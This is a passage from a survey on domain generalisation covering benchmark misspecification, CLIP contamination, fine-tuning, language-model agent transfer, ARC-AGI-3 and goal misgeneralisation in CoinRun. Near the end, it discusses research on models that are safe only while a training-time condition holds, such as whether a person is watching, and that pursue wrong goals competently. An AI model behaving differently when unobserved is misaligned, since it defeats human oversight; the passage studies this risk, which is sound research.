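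Suppose one pair of models agrees on 84% of in-distribution inputs and 66% of inputs from the new environment, and another pair agrees on 92% and 79%. After the same transformation, the line through these points has a slope of about 1 and an intercept of about −0.59, as in the example above. Without labeling any of the new inputs, the developer can predict that a model with 90% in-distribution accuracy will have about 76% accuracy in the new environment.

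The method fails when models share an unstable feature. On Colored MNIST, two networks that both classify by colour agree on nearly every image in every environment, even as their accuracy falls from 85% to 10%. *ODP-Bench* (2025) found a similar weakness when it compared ten ways of predicting out-of-distribution performance on 29 datasets. The methods failed on datasets whose groups are defined by a strong unstable correlation between an attribute and the label.

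To check whether the groups themselves were the problem, *ODP-Bench* split PACS by class, which creates groups without such a correlation. Agreement ranked the models well on these groups, with rank correlations between 0.68 and 0.92, where 1 is a perfect ranking. Prediction without labels therefore seems to work least well for the shifts that invariance methods are meant to handle.

### When a benchmark can reveal reliance on unstable features

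On most benchmarks, models that are more accurate in-distribution are also more accurate in new environments, a pattern called accuracy on the line. This is a problem for the field because a model that relies on unstable features should gain accuracy in training environments and lose it in new ones, so the best models in-distribution should often do worse elsewhere. One explanation is that harmful unstable features are rare. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, argue instead that the benchmarks don't contain the shifts they are supposed to test.

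They derive necessary and sufficient conditions for a shift to reveal reliance on unstable features. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025), an account of the work for general readers, calls a benchmark misspecified if models that use every correlation in the training data still generalise well to the test data. In a benchmark that can reveal such reliance, a model using only stable features has to do better in the test environment than a model using everything that helped in training:

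$$\text{acc}_{\text{test}}(f_{\text{stable}}) > \text{acc}_{\text{test}}(f_{\text{all}})$$

It isn't enough for the unstable feature's relation to the label to change. In Colored MNIST, colour agrees with the label in 85% of the pooled training images and shape in 75%. Suppose several networks read shape equally well, but differ in how often they follow colour when the two conflict. If a network follows colour in a share $s$ of these conflicts, and colour agrees with the label in a share $q$ of test images, its accuracies are

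$$\text{acc}_{\text{in}} = 0.75 + 0.10\,s, \qquad \text{acc}_{\text{test}} = 0.75 + (q - 0.75)\,s$$

| Share of conflicts in which the network follows colour | In-distribution accuracy | Test accuracy, $q = 80\%$ | Test accuracy, $q = 70\%$ | Test accuracy, $q = 10\%$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Half | 80% | 77.5% | 72.5% | 42.5% |
| All | 85% | 80% | 70% | 10% |

At $q = 80\%$, colour is less reliable, but the networks that use it most still have the highest test accuracy. The points lie on a rising line, so a researcher would conclude that ERM generalises best. The line is flat at $q = 75\%$ and slopes downward only at lower values, where the networks that avoid colour have higher test accuracy.

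Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues checked widely used datasets, including some from DomainBed and WILDS, and found that most show accuracy on the line. They conclude that those datasets are unsuitable for testing robustness to unstable features. They list the few datasets that meet the conditions, and suggest looking for natural interventions, such as a pandemic, when building new ones.

If most benchmarks are misspecified, ERM's success on them is weak evidence about invariance methods. Correctly discarding an unstable feature lowers a method's accuracy on a misspecified benchmark.

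DomainBed's average gives very little weight to the opposite case. The only test environment where relying on colour clearly lowers accuracy is the reversed one in Colored MNIST, which is one of three environments in one of seven datasets. A method that improved accuracy there from 10% to 75% and matched ERM everywhere else would raise the overall average by only 3.1 points. The other datasets may contain test environments where relying on other unstable features lowers accuracy, but the ranking can't show this.

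A rising line also depends on which models the researcher compares, so it does not prove that a benchmark is misspecified. Suppose all the networks follow colour in half of the cases where colour and shape conflict, but their accuracy at reading shape ranges from 65% to 75%. In-distribution accuracy then runs from 75% to 80%, and accuracy in the reversed environment from 37.5% to 42.5%. The points form a perfect rising line, although every network loses 37.5 points and a network using only shape would do far better in the reversed environment. Researchers can learn about the unstable feature from the line only if some of the models rely on it less than others.

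### Failures hidden inside an average

A benchmark can also include the right test but hide its result by averaging it with others. Suppose a better model raises accuracy from 70% to 85% on four fifths of the test images, but lowers it from 50% to 30% on the rest. Overall accuracy rises from 66% to 74%, so the improvement looks general.

Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, searched for subsets of test examples on which networks with higher in-distribution accuracy had lower test accuracy. They trained hundreds or thousands of networks per dataset, recorded which test examples each network got right, and used an optimisation method to find the subsets. They then checked the correlation on networks they had not used in the search.

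| Test data | Number of test examples | Largest subset with a correlation of −0.3 or lower | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays from a new source | 71,433 | 55,000 | 77% |
| Online comments about different groups | 52,823 | 25,000 | 47% |
| Tissue images, hospital 5 | 146,722 | 60,000 | 41% |
| VLCS, photographs from a new collection | 2,656 | 800 | 30% |
| Tissue images, hospital 4 | 129,838 | 35,000 | 27% |
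| Animals at a new camera location | 6,122 | 1,500 | 25% |
| PACS, sketches | 3,929 | 250 | 6% |

For the chest X-rays, the correlation was 0.86 over all the images and −0.60 in the subset. Random subsets had strong positive correlations, and the images that networks most often got wrong had correlations near zero, so the result is not simply an effect of picking hard or mislabelled images. The result also held when the search and the check used different families of networks.

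The check tested new networks on the same images, so it shows that other networks share the failure, but not that it would recur with new patients. What the subsets have in common is also hard to identify. In the X-ray data, models that were better overall did worse on patients with an enlarged central part of the chest or certain conditions of the lung lining. Most of the other datasets lack the records needed for such an analysis, and descriptions generated by a vision-language model were inconsistent.

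Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues are also more cautious in the published abstract than in the preprint. They say in the preprint that accuracy on the line often results from combining different kinds of examples, but in the published abstract they say only that it can.

### Is ERM enough?

The case for ERM is that it matched specialised methods on datasets that others had assembled for many different purposes. If harmful unstable features were common, ERM should have done worse than those methods on some of the datasets. Nastl and Hardt's results support this argument, since predictors that used all the available inputs did best on all 16 of their tasks. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues also mention the view that a correlation which holds across the test data as a whole isn't spurious. On that view, discarding it reduces accuracy without any benefit.

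Preferring benchmarks without accuracy on the line, as Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues recommend, also risks circular reasoning. If researchers keep only the datasets on which ordinarily good models do badly, ERM will look bad on them. Researchers could use such a collection to find which method copes best with harmful unstable features, but not to estimate how often those features occur.

Relying on ERM is hardest to justify when an average is the wrong measure. Stanford HAI describes a collection of lung images in which many patients with a collapsed lung already had a chest tube, which doctors insert after the diagnosis. A model that detects the tube can score well at any hospital that treats such patients but miss patients who have not yet been diagnosed, for whom it would be most useful. Testing at more hospitals would not reveal the problem if the tube were equally common in all of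 them.

The two positions concern different questions, so they conflict less than they seem to. ERM is a reasonable default for a developer who expects shifts like those in the benchmarks and cares about average accuracy. The benchmark results give little support to using it when the developer has a specific reason to suspect an unstable feature, or when failures in a small group would be serious. In those cases, a direct test, such as scoring untreated patients separately, is more informative. Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025), in *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Prediction Shortcuts?*, take this approach to question-answering models, comparing their out-of-distribution scores with specific failures that researchers had already documented.

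### What a sound report contains

A report should give the accuracy in every test environment along with the average. For ERM on PACS, the average is 85.7%, but accuracy in the worst environment is 78.0%. The report should also state the number of environments, because the same model's worst accuracy will usually be lower across 40 hospitals than across four.

The spread between environments is different from the uncertainty of the average, though the two are easily confused. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz report an average accuracy of 85.7% for ERM on PACS, with a standard error of 0.5 points, which reflects how much the average changed when they repeated the study. The standard deviation between the four environments is about 9 points. This standard deviation is more relevant to someone planning to use the method on a fifth style of picture, although four environments give only a rough estimate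 of it.

Some environments are harder than others for any model. Suppose a network trained without cartoons scores 78% on them. That is excellent if a network trained on cartoons reaches only 80% on new ones, but it shows a large loss from the shift if that network reaches 97%. Where there is enough labelled data, a report should include the score of a model trained on the test environment.

Researchers should report model selection in as much detail as training, including which validation data they used, how many hyperparameter settings they tried, how they chose the range, and whether they used one setting for all the test environments. They should label any result that relied on validation data from the test environments, and give the ERM baseline the same access to that data.

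Accuracy alone also doesn't show whether a model's confidence falls as it makes more mistakes. *Subtype Robustness Is Not Just Accuracy* (2026) tested image classifiers on subtypes that were missing from training, such as new kinds of animal within a familiar class. On three of the four datasets, accuracy fell by 29 to 40 percentage points. Across all four, average confidence fell by only 2 to 16 points. It was still between 64% and 90%, while accuracy was between 30% and 70%. Confidence also became less useful for telling right answers from wrong ones. A hospital that sends only low-confidence cases to a doctor would miss many of the new errors, so evaluations should compare confidence with accuracy in each environment.

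Finally, a report should name the pretraining data, because a network pretrained on a large collection of web images may have already seen sketches and cartoons like those held out as unseen.

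## Are large pretrained models robust, or have they already seen the test environments?

Pretrained models, which learn from a large general dataset before being adapted to a particular task, often do well in environments that a benchmark treats as unseen. The benchmark's designers kept those environments out of the benchmark's training data, but they had no control over the web pages the model had learned from earlier. If those pages included the kind of data that the test treats as unseen, this is called domain contamination.

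### CLIP's success with sketches and paintings

Image classifiers trained on ImageNet, a collection of about 1.3 million labelled images, lose much of their accuracy on sketches, paintings and cartoons because nearly all ImageNet images are photographs. CLIP, which Radford and colleagues introduced in 2021, did far better on such images.

CLIP learns from web images and their captions. One network turns each image into a vector, and a second network does the same for each caption. For a batch of $N$ pairs, training lowers the loss

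$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \frac{\exp(s_{ii}/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(s_{ij}/\tau)}$$

together with the same loss with images and captions swapped. Here $s_{ij}$ is the cosine similarity between image $i$ and caption $j$, and $\tau$ sets how much small differences in similarity count. The loss is low when each image is closer to its own caption than to the others.

A user can then classify images without labelled examples, which is called zero-shot classification. The user writes a caption for each class, such as "a photo of a dog", and picks the class whose caption is most similar to the image. With $\tau = 0.01$, similarities of 0.28 to one caption and 0.25 to another give odds of about 20 to 1 in favour of the first class.

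CLIP differed from ImageNet classifiers in its training objective, its use of language, and the size and content of its dataset. In 2022, Fang and colleagues traced its robustness to the distribution of its training data and found that the other differences mattered little. The training data could explain the robustness in two ways. The variety of web photographs might teach CLIP features that carry over to drawings, which would make it robust to the shift. Or the web data might include many drawings, in which case the shift is much smaller than it looks.

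A first attempt to test whether CLIP is robust or had already seen the test environments removed training images that closely resembled the test images, and CLIP still did well. But removing close matches to the test sketches left other sketches in the training data. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) later showed that at least 6.4% of the remaining images, more than 11 million, were still sketches, paintings or similar.

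### Training CLIP without drawings

Mayilvahanan and colleagues therefore removed the whole category, which they call renditions:

1. They started from LAION-400M, a public collection of 400 million web images with captions, and removed near-duplicates. About 200 million images remained.
2. They labelled 19,000 of these by hand as natural, rendition or ambiguous. An image with fine-grained texture counted as natural, and one with flat or simplified texture as a rendition.
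3. They trained classifiers on 13,000 of the labelled images and set the thresholds so that 98% of the validation images accepted for each category belonged there.
4. They ran the classifiers on the whole collection, which gave 57 million natural images and 16 million renditions.

The strict thresholds excluded almost two thirds of the collection from both sets. The test sets also needed cleaning. In a sample of 1,000 images from one test set of paintings, 101 were natural images and another 104 were ambiguous.

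Mayilvahanan and colleagues then trained the same CLIP architecture from scratch on several datasets of 57 million images each.

| Training images | Accuracy on natural images | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Natural images only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| 13 million replaced by renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| 16 million replaced by renditions | 38.6% | 42.1% |
| Random sample of the web collection | 37.0% | 39.6% |

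Replacing less than a quarter of the natural images with renditions more than doubled accuracy on renditions and lowered accuracy on natural images by less than one point. Dataset size and architecture stayed the same, so the kind of training image explains most of CLIP's success on renditions. The true effect may be slightly larger, because the imperfect filter probably left a few renditions in the natural set.

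The natural-only model still scored well above chance on renditions, so some of what a model learns from photographs carries over to drawings. In a further experiment, models trained on more natural images needed far fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy on renditions. The best ratio of renditions to natural images is unclear, because the paper's text puts it between 1:3 and 1:1, while a figure caption puts it between 1:1 and 3:1.

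On unusual photographs, such as those of objects in odd positions, the natural-only model had the same effective robustness as ordinary CLIP. Training on varied photographs could make a model robust to new kinds of photograph, but the 57 million web photographs may well have included objects in odd positions, since the filter removed only renditions.

Mayilvahanan and colleagues expect the result to hold for larger datasets because the pattern was stable from 4 million to 57 million images. Across that range, models trained without renditions were about 40% as accurate on most rendition test sets as models trained on an equally large random sample. The result could plausibly hold for today's much larger training sets, but this is untested. Testing it would require access to the training data, and the data for the original CLIP are not public.

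### Fine-tuning without losing pretrained features

Developers usually fine-tune a pretrained model, continuing its training on labelled data for their own task. This can destroy some of the robustness from pretraining. Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2024), in *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, fine-tuned a CLIP model on five DomainBed datasets and tested it on the environment held out from each. Fine-tuning with ERM gave an average accuracy of 65.5%, compared with 71.5% for the same model without fine-tuning.

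Fine-tuning lowered accuracy on four of the five datasets, including PACS, where it fell from 97.0% to 85.2%. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz had reached 85.7% on PACS in 2020 starting from a model pretrained on ImageNet, so ordinary fine-tuning seems to have cancelled CLIP's advantage there. Fine-tuning helped only on TerraIncognita, a set of wildlife photographs from automatic cameras, where it raised accuracy from 33.2% to 39.0%.

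One remedy is to penalise the distance from the pretrained weights $\theta_0$:

$$\min_\theta \; R(\theta) + \frac{\mu}{2}\,\lVert \theta - \theta_0 \rVert^2$$

where $R$ is the risk on the training data. Suppose the risk has curvature $h$ along some direction in the space of weights. The penalised optimum then lies a fraction $h/(h+\mu)$ of the way from the pretrained value to the value that fits the training data best. With $\mu = 1$, the weights move 90% of the way where $h = 9$ and 9% of the way where $h = 0.1$. Training therefore changes what the new data strongly determine and leaves most of the rest alone. If the new data are photographs, features useful only for sketches may be among what it leaves alone.

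Other methods apply the same idea to the network's features or outputs instead of its weights. MIRO, for example, keeps the intermediate features related to those of the pretrained model. A third approach trains the new final layer first, with everything else frozen, to reduce damage to the pretrained features. The new layer starts with random weights, so if the whole network is trained at once, the layer's early errors can worsen features that were already good.

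Weight averaging uses the mean of several sets of weights from a training run, or of the pretrained and fine-tuned weights. Late in training, the weights often bounce between the sides of a valley in the loss, and their average lies nearer the middle. Researchers also hope it lies in a flatter part of the valley. If a new environment moves the lowest point by a distance $d$ along a direction with curvature $h$, the extra loss is about $\tfrac{1}{2}hd^2$, so a tenth of the curvature gives a tenth of the extra loss. Averaging works only if the weights lie in the same valley, which is likely within one fine-tuning run but not for networks trained separately.

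In Teterwak and colleagues' comparison, weight averaging raised the overall accuracy of fine-tuned models from 65.5% to 73.6%, MIRO raised it to 75.0%, and the two together raised it to 77.7%. CLIPood, which averages weights and also regularises the outputs using CLIP's text network, did best at 78.1%. These methods preserve what CLIP had already learned, and they did far better than CORAL, the method from the earlier DomainBed study that aligns features across training environments, which scored 65.0%.

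### Images that CLIP had not matched to their labels

To find out where these gains come from, Teterwak and colleagues split the test images by how closely CLIP matched them to their correct class before fine-tuning. They measured this as the cosine similarity between CLIP's vector for the image and its vector for a caption naming the class. They discarded images scoring below 0.15, where many labels were wrong, and above 0.40, where the class name was often printed in the picture. Of the remaining images, they called those scoring above 0.21 "in-pretraining" and the others "out-of-pretraining".

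| Model | All images | Well aligned | Poorly aligned |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP without fine-tuning | 71.5% | 79.0% | 48.1% |
| ERM | 65.5% | 71.1% | 47.0% |
| MIRO with weight averaging | 77.7% | 84.1% | 57.2% |
| CLIPood | 78.1% | 84.7% | 57.1% |
| Model tuned on the test environment too | 86.8% | 91.0% | 75.8% |

CLIPood loses 27.6 points between well-aligned and poorly aligned images. The model tuned on the test environment also loses 15.2 points, so some of CLIPood's drop occurs because the poorly aligned images are harder. They often show a small object in a busy scene, such as a car in front of a historic building. The gap between CLIPood and the model tuned on the test environment is a better measure of CLIPood's shortfall, and it grows from 6.3 to 18.7 points.

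Much of the growth comes from the wildlife photographs. On the poorly aligned ones, CLIPood scores 19.9% and the target-tuned model 83.2%. Pretraining left a modest gap on the other four datasets, where CLIPood averages 90.0% against the target-tuned model's 90.4% on well-aligned images, and 66.4% against 74.0% on poorly aligned ones. For the wildlife photographs, a few labelled examples from the new cameras would probably be more useful than any of these methods.

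Teterwak and colleagues conclude that current methods mostly exploit pretrained features instead of learning new ones that generalise. The results support this, though the methods improve on ERM by up to ten points even on poorly aligned images. The split also partly favours the conclusion, because all the methods start from CLIP and the split selects images on which CLIP was already weak.

Despite its name, the out-of-pretraining set may contain images much like those in the pretraining data, because the score measures how well CLIP matched an image to its label, and CLIP can fail to learn from an image it has seen. Teterwak and colleagues also looked up each test image's nearest neighbour in LAION-400M, and how similar the two were predicted accuracy only weakly. This is compatible with the experiment on renditions, since a model can learn how sketches look in general without having seen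 one that closely resembles the test sketch.

Yu and colleagues recommend pretraining without labels or captions, so that the model cannot learn the test classes in advance. But a model pretrained on unlabelled web images will still have seen sketches, so sketches are an unseen environment only if they are filtered out of the pretraining data.

### Language-model agents in unfamiliar environments

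A language-model agent reads a description of its situation, chooses an action, and reads what happened. Developers improve such agents with reinforcement learning, in which the agent attempts each task several times and training makes the actions in better-than-average attempts more likely. Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, trained agents in one of five text environments and tested them in the other four. The environments were an online shop (WebShop), question answering with a search engine (SearchQA), crafting in Minecraft (TextCraft), household tasks (ALFWorld) and a grid world (BabyAI).

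The results for a model with 7 billion parameters were:

| Training environment | Change in the same environment | Average change in the other four |
|---|---|---|
| WebShop | +57.9 points | +4.8 points |
| SearchQA | +14.9 | +5.9 |
| TextCraft | +47.3 | +6.7 |
| ALFWorld | +65.4 | +3.1 |
| BabyAI | +21.8 | −3.2 |

The average gain in unseen environments was 3.4 points, and a smaller model gained 3.3. Shifts within an environment were much easier to handle. Training the 7-billion-parameter model on easy shopping tasks alone raised its score on hard ones from 17.4 to 77.5.

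Transfer was best where two environments required the same skill. Training with the search engine taught the agent to search for key details instead of pasting in the whole instruction, and its shopping score rose from 28.6 to 47.1. Training in BabyAI lowered that score to 10.3. BabyAI lists the available actions at every step, and Xi and colleagues conclude that the agent came to rely on the list, which the shop does not provide. Relying on the list is much like a classifier relying on colour, since the shortcut works in every training episode and fails elsewhere.

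*Paying Less Generalization Tax* (Liu, Guan and colleagues, 2026) more often found losses. After the agent trained in the shop, its success at household tasks fell from 25.8% to 10.8%. After it trained on Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, its success in the shop fell from 34.4% to 15.0%. The second result is weaker evidence about unseen environments. The starting model had already been trained briefly in the shop to raise its success from near zero, so part of what it lost was a recently learned skill.

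Adding irrelevant text to the descriptions during training, such as a remark that a wall is blue, reduced some of the losses in performance. The Sokoban agent reached 24.8% in the shop, up from 15.0%, and the shop agent reached 17.8% at household tasks, up from 10.8%. The shop agent's success at Sokoban fell slightly, from 12.8% to 11.0%. The method resembles domain randomisation in simulators, but the added text doesn't have to resemble the test environment.

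A warm-up stage of imitation training before reinforcement learning helped preserve the agent's performance in the environments it covered, but made performance in the others more prone to decline. When the agent then trained in the shop, its success at household tasks, which the warm-up included, fell by 22% of its starting value, compared with 58% without the warm-up. Its success at Sokoban, which the warm-up left out, fell by 36%, whereas it rose by 2% without the warm-up. Liu and colleagues therefore recommend a broad mix of data when the deployment environment is unknown. They also found that letting the agent reason step by step helped preserve its performance in environments other than the one it trained in.

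Training an agent to predict what its actions will do may help it transfer somewhat better to new kinds of tasks. In *Policy and World Modeling Co-Training for Language Agents* (2026), a small agent trained only on household tasks succeeded at 5.7% of shopping tasks with ordinary reinforcement learning and 10.8% when prediction training was added.

The most favourable result comes from a model that only predicts how environments respond. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) trained a language model to predict a computer terminal's responses to commands, which raised its score there by 14.2 points. Its scores also rose by 11.5 points for software-engineering environments, 11.8 for search and 5.0 for a set of other tools. The paper attributes this to general knowledge of how environments respond. The model may also have been partly learning what the task was, since it had never been trained to simulate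 an environment and the gains began within the first ten training steps. Predicting responses also transfers more easily than choosing a good sequence of actions, because the predictor doesn't have to work out how to reach a goal.

In all these studies, "unseen" means only that the environment was absent from the later training. Xi and colleagues used language models released years after WebShop, ALFWorld and BabyAI became public, so the pretraining text may include descriptions or even transcripts of these environments. The small gains elsewhere are therefore measured against a starting model whose prior exposure to the test environments is unknown.

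### ARC-AGI-3

A benchmark can reduce contamination by withholding its test environments. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published in September 2026, describes a set of new turn-based games that come without instructions. The player must explore, work out the rules and the goal, then plan a solution. The score depends on whether the player finishes and how many actions it needs. People can solve every game, and about 500 members of the public supplied the baseline for the number of actions. The blogger ddxgz's *ARC-AGI-3 shows there is still a huge gap* reports that the benchmark has 135 games, divided into public, semi-private and fully private sets.

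When the benchmark was released in March 2026, the best model scored 0.50% on the semi-private games, according to the foundation's paper on the benchmark. ddxgz reports that GPT-5.5 later scored 0.43% and Claude Opus 4.7 0.18%. In September, GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% under the same provider-neutral conditions, which ARC Prize calls the Standard harness. A harness is the software that passes the game to the model, returns the model's actions and determines what stays in the model's memory.

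With a different harness, Astra scored 99.9%. The standard harness keeps only the notes the model chooses to write. The other also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories, using features OpenAI designed. The games are equally unfamiliar in both, so the 37-point difference reflects memory during play. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had described a similar effect. In one game where no leading model on the public leaderboard had got past the first level, GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels once it could retain its reasoning.

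The low scores in spring therefore partly measured how little the models could remember, and do not show that the models were unable to deal with new rules. But memory cannot explain the whole rise to 62.7%, because that score comes from the standard harness. The score is strong evidence that Astra can work out unseen games, since ARC Prize had withheld the games and Astra could not have memorised solutions to them.

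Developers can practise on the public games, which share a format with the withheld ones, so a semi-private game may be more like a new hospital in a familiar chain than a new kind of place. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that some independent researchers attribute Astra's record scores to heavy prompt optimisation. The scores alone are not enough to determine how much practice or optimisation contributed. Results on the fully private games would be useful, because testing a hosted model on the semi-private ones means sending those games to the company's servers.

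ARC-AGI-3 also measures a different ability from most tests of domain generalisation, where a fixed predictor must be right about a new environment straight away. Astra gathers information by acting, and its notes record where objects are, what each control does and which moves to make next. In one experiment with a code tool, it wrote a program to solve a maze, added rules for moving guards, and compared its predictions with what happened. This process is closer to test-time adaptation, even though Astra's weights need not change, because success depends on data from the new environment.

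That approach works well when mistakes made while exploring do little harm and the rules stay the same. ARC Prize points out that its games are deterministic, have fixed goals, and do not represent the complexity of the real world. A wrong move in a game wastes a few actions, but a model that reads X-rays at a new hospital may get no feedback for weeks, and its first mistakes affect patients.

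## What should be done about a shift that cannot be removed?

Some differences between training and use remain whatever a developer does. Nobody could have collected scans of COVID-19 patients in 2018, and a company that sells household robots can't photograph every kitchen its robots will work in. Researchers favour four responses: widening training further, training for robustness, retraining often, or accepting that some errors will happen and making the system cautious in unfamiliar situations.

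### The case for each response

Training on more varied data has the strongest record. Mayilvahanan and colleagues found that including drawings and paintings in CLIP's training data more than doubled its accuracy on such images. The developer doesn't have to know which feature would mislead the model, because varied data can break many accidental correlations at once.

Training for robustness matters most when the first mistakes are serious and no data from the new environment exist yet. In medicine, for example, retraining would come too late for the first patients. A predictor that ignores an unstable feature works from the first day if the developer or the training method identified the right feature to ignore.

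The argument for frequent retraining is that a system then only has to cope with the change since its last update. Suppose an unstable feature becomes wrong in another 2% of cases each month. A model updated once a year faces a change of up to 24 percentage points, while one updated monthly faces at most 2. Frequent retraining doesn't help with a sudden change or an irreversible mistake.

Retraining can also make a shift worse if the system influences its own data. *AI Safety Landscape for Large Language Models* (2024) describes this effect in recommender systems, where showing an item more often makes people choose it more often. Suppose users like two songs equally, but the system shows one of them 60% of the time. If each retraining squares the odds in favour of that song, its share rises to 69%, then 84%, then 96%.

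A cautious system only has to recognise that it may not know the right action, which can be easier than finding it. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) describes how safety engineers already work in a similar way. They define the conditions in which a system is supposed to operate, called its operational design domain, and make safety claims only for those conditions. A monitor checks during use whether the system has left them, and the developers decide in advance what should happen if it has.

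Hodge and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a traffic-sign detector for European cars. A Chinese sign is outside the detector's design domain, while a rare European sign is inside it but may have too few training examples. The model may also have failed to learn another sign that was in the training data, because of how its developers set up the training. A monitor that compares inputs with the training data could flag the Chinese sign and the rare one, but it might miss the one the model failed to learn.

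### Whether training data determine the right behaviour

Benjamin Plaut, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, argues for caution in roughly these steps:

1. If a system behaved well in training and does harm in use, the likely cause is some difference between the two.
2. Training can't cover every situation that an agent will meet in the open world, and new situations keep arising after training ends.
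3. In some of those situations, the training data are compatible with several behaviours. Suppose a robot learned to make coffee on counters that held only mugs and ingredients, and it now finds a vase in the way. Nothing in its training indicates whether breaking the vase would be good, bad or unimportant.
4. The agent therefore needs information from outside its training data.
5. People can't supply it by watching every agent all the time. There are too few of them, and they react too slowly. An AI supervisor could misjudge the same situations.
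6. The agent should therefore recognise when it is in unfamiliar territory, ask for help, and do something safe until help arrives.

*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) generalizes the ambiguity to any condition that held throughout training and will fail in deployment, such as "the year is 2026". The paper defines "saferous" to mean safe while the condition holds and dangerous otherwise. Every safe response in training was also saferous, so the same training could equally have taught the system to be saferous. The paper adds that most jailbreaks, prompts that get around a language model's safety training, can be seen as introducing such a condition.

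This follows from a simple count. Suppose there are $n$ possible inputs and $k$ possible answers, and the learner has seen the right answer for $m$ of the inputs. Then $k^{n-m}$ rules fit the data, and for any unseen input, each answer is correct under $k^{n-m-1}$ of them. With ten inputs, two possible answers and seven inputs seen, eight rules fit, and each answer to a given unseen input is correct under four of them. Ebtekar and colleagues apply the same count to whole problems, which shows that a learning method's success on earlier problems can't by itself justify using it on the next one.

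Like the earlier argument about guarantees, these arguments rule out robustness from training data alone, but not robustness from that data combined with a correct prior assumption. Counting the rules implies guesswork only if all of them are equally plausible, and every practical learning method favours some rules over others.

Ebtekar and colleagues propose favouring rules that a short computer program can express, where the program may use any information the learner already has. A program of $L$ bits gets a weight of $2^{-L}$. If stating the condition in "saferous" takes 20 extra bits, the odds in favour of "safe" are about a million to one ($2^{20}$). If it takes only five, the odds are 32 to one. Training can't change these odds, because both rules fit every training example equally well. Conditions that are easy to state, such as whether a person is watching, are therefore more worrying.

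Their theorem states that no predictor can score much better than this ideal learner unless the predictor's code contains extra information about the data. The score is the logarithm of the probability given to what happened. The theorem doesn't guarantee that the predictions will be right, and no computer can run the ideal learner exactly.

The vase example depends heavily on what else the robot knows. A robot controlled by a language model can draw on a great deal of text in which people are upset about broken vases, so it has good reason to go around the vase. It may not be able to tell from the same text whether someone has finished with a half-full cup on the counter. Plaut's third step is therefore right about some situations, but which ones depends on the information available, and developers can reduce their number by supplying more.

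Ebtekar and colleagues suggest a way to tell whether fixing a failure requires a better algorithm or more information. If a classifier recognises waterbirds by the water behind them, for example, the test is whether the ideal learner would make the same mistake given the same data. If it would, the developer has to add data or an assumption; otherwise, a better general-purpose algorithm might fix the problem. Nobody can carry out this test exactly, but it helps explain why robust training objectives have helped in some problems and not in others.

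### CoinRun and goal misgeneralisation

The standard example of an ambiguous goal is CoinRun, a simple video game in which an agent starts at the left of a level, avoids monsters and tries to reach a coin. In training, the coin is always at the far right. *CoinRun* (2023) describes an agent trained this way on 100,000 levels for 200 million time steps. When the coin is somewhere else, such an agent still avoids the monsters but often jumps over the coin and runs to the right-hand wall.

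*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) distinguishes this from a failure of capability. The CoinRun agent plays well but pursues the wrong goal, whereas an agent that fell into lava in an unfamiliar level would be playing badly. In other settings, competent pursuit of a wrong goal could do more damage than incompetence. "Reach the coin" and "go right" earned the same reward in every training level, so the reward favored neither. A preference for simple rules might not have helped either, since "go right" is arguably simpler.

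Wider training solved the problem in this game. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that an agent trained with coins spread evenly over the rightmost 20% of the level found coins placed anywhere. Four fifths of the positions were new, which counts against the idea that training has to cover nearly everything. But the experimenters knew to vary the coin's position.

Using data from the new levels can also help. In *CoinRun*, an agent called ACE continued to learn in the test levels without reward information, and the paper reports that it pursued the correct goal. An agent can learn from unrewarded experience that coins and right-hand walls no longer go together, but not which of them the designers wanted it to reach. A method that succeeds this way must therefore also include some preference between the two.

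*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* suggests that invariance training might also help, but this method would need training environments in which the coin's position varies. Minimax regret has a similar requirement. Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that the developer can train on levels that separate the two goals, and they mention asking an expert as one alternative when no such levels are available before deployment.

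### Detectors that asked too late

In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) tested whether an agent could avoid goal misgeneralization in CoinRun by asking for help. They trained one agent with the coin always at the far right and another with the coin in random places. The first agent then played 1,000 levels with misplaced coins. Whenever it asked for help, the second agent chose its next action.

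Five of the rules for asking used the agent's uncertainty about its next action. Under one, for example, the agent asked whenever the probability of its preferred action fell below a threshold. The experimenters set the thresholds from training levels, so a threshold at the 20th percentile would have triggered a request in 20% of time steps on those levels. Two other rules used Deep-SVDD, an anomaly detector that learns what normal observations look like and scores how far a new one departs from them. One applied it to the raw image, and the other to the agent's internal representation of the image.

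All the rules for when to ask for help improved on playing without it. But asking at random moments, at the same overall rate, clearly beat the five rules based on uncertainty and did about as well as the anomaly detectors.

The agents that relied on uncertainty mostly asked for help when they reached the right-hand wall and found no coin, and rarely when they passed the coin. A threshold that triggered requests in 20% of training steps also triggered them in about 20% of steps in the new levels, which suggests that the agent was hardly more uncertain overall than in training. Trinh and colleagues suspect that random requests did better because they brought in the expert before the agent had made its mistake.

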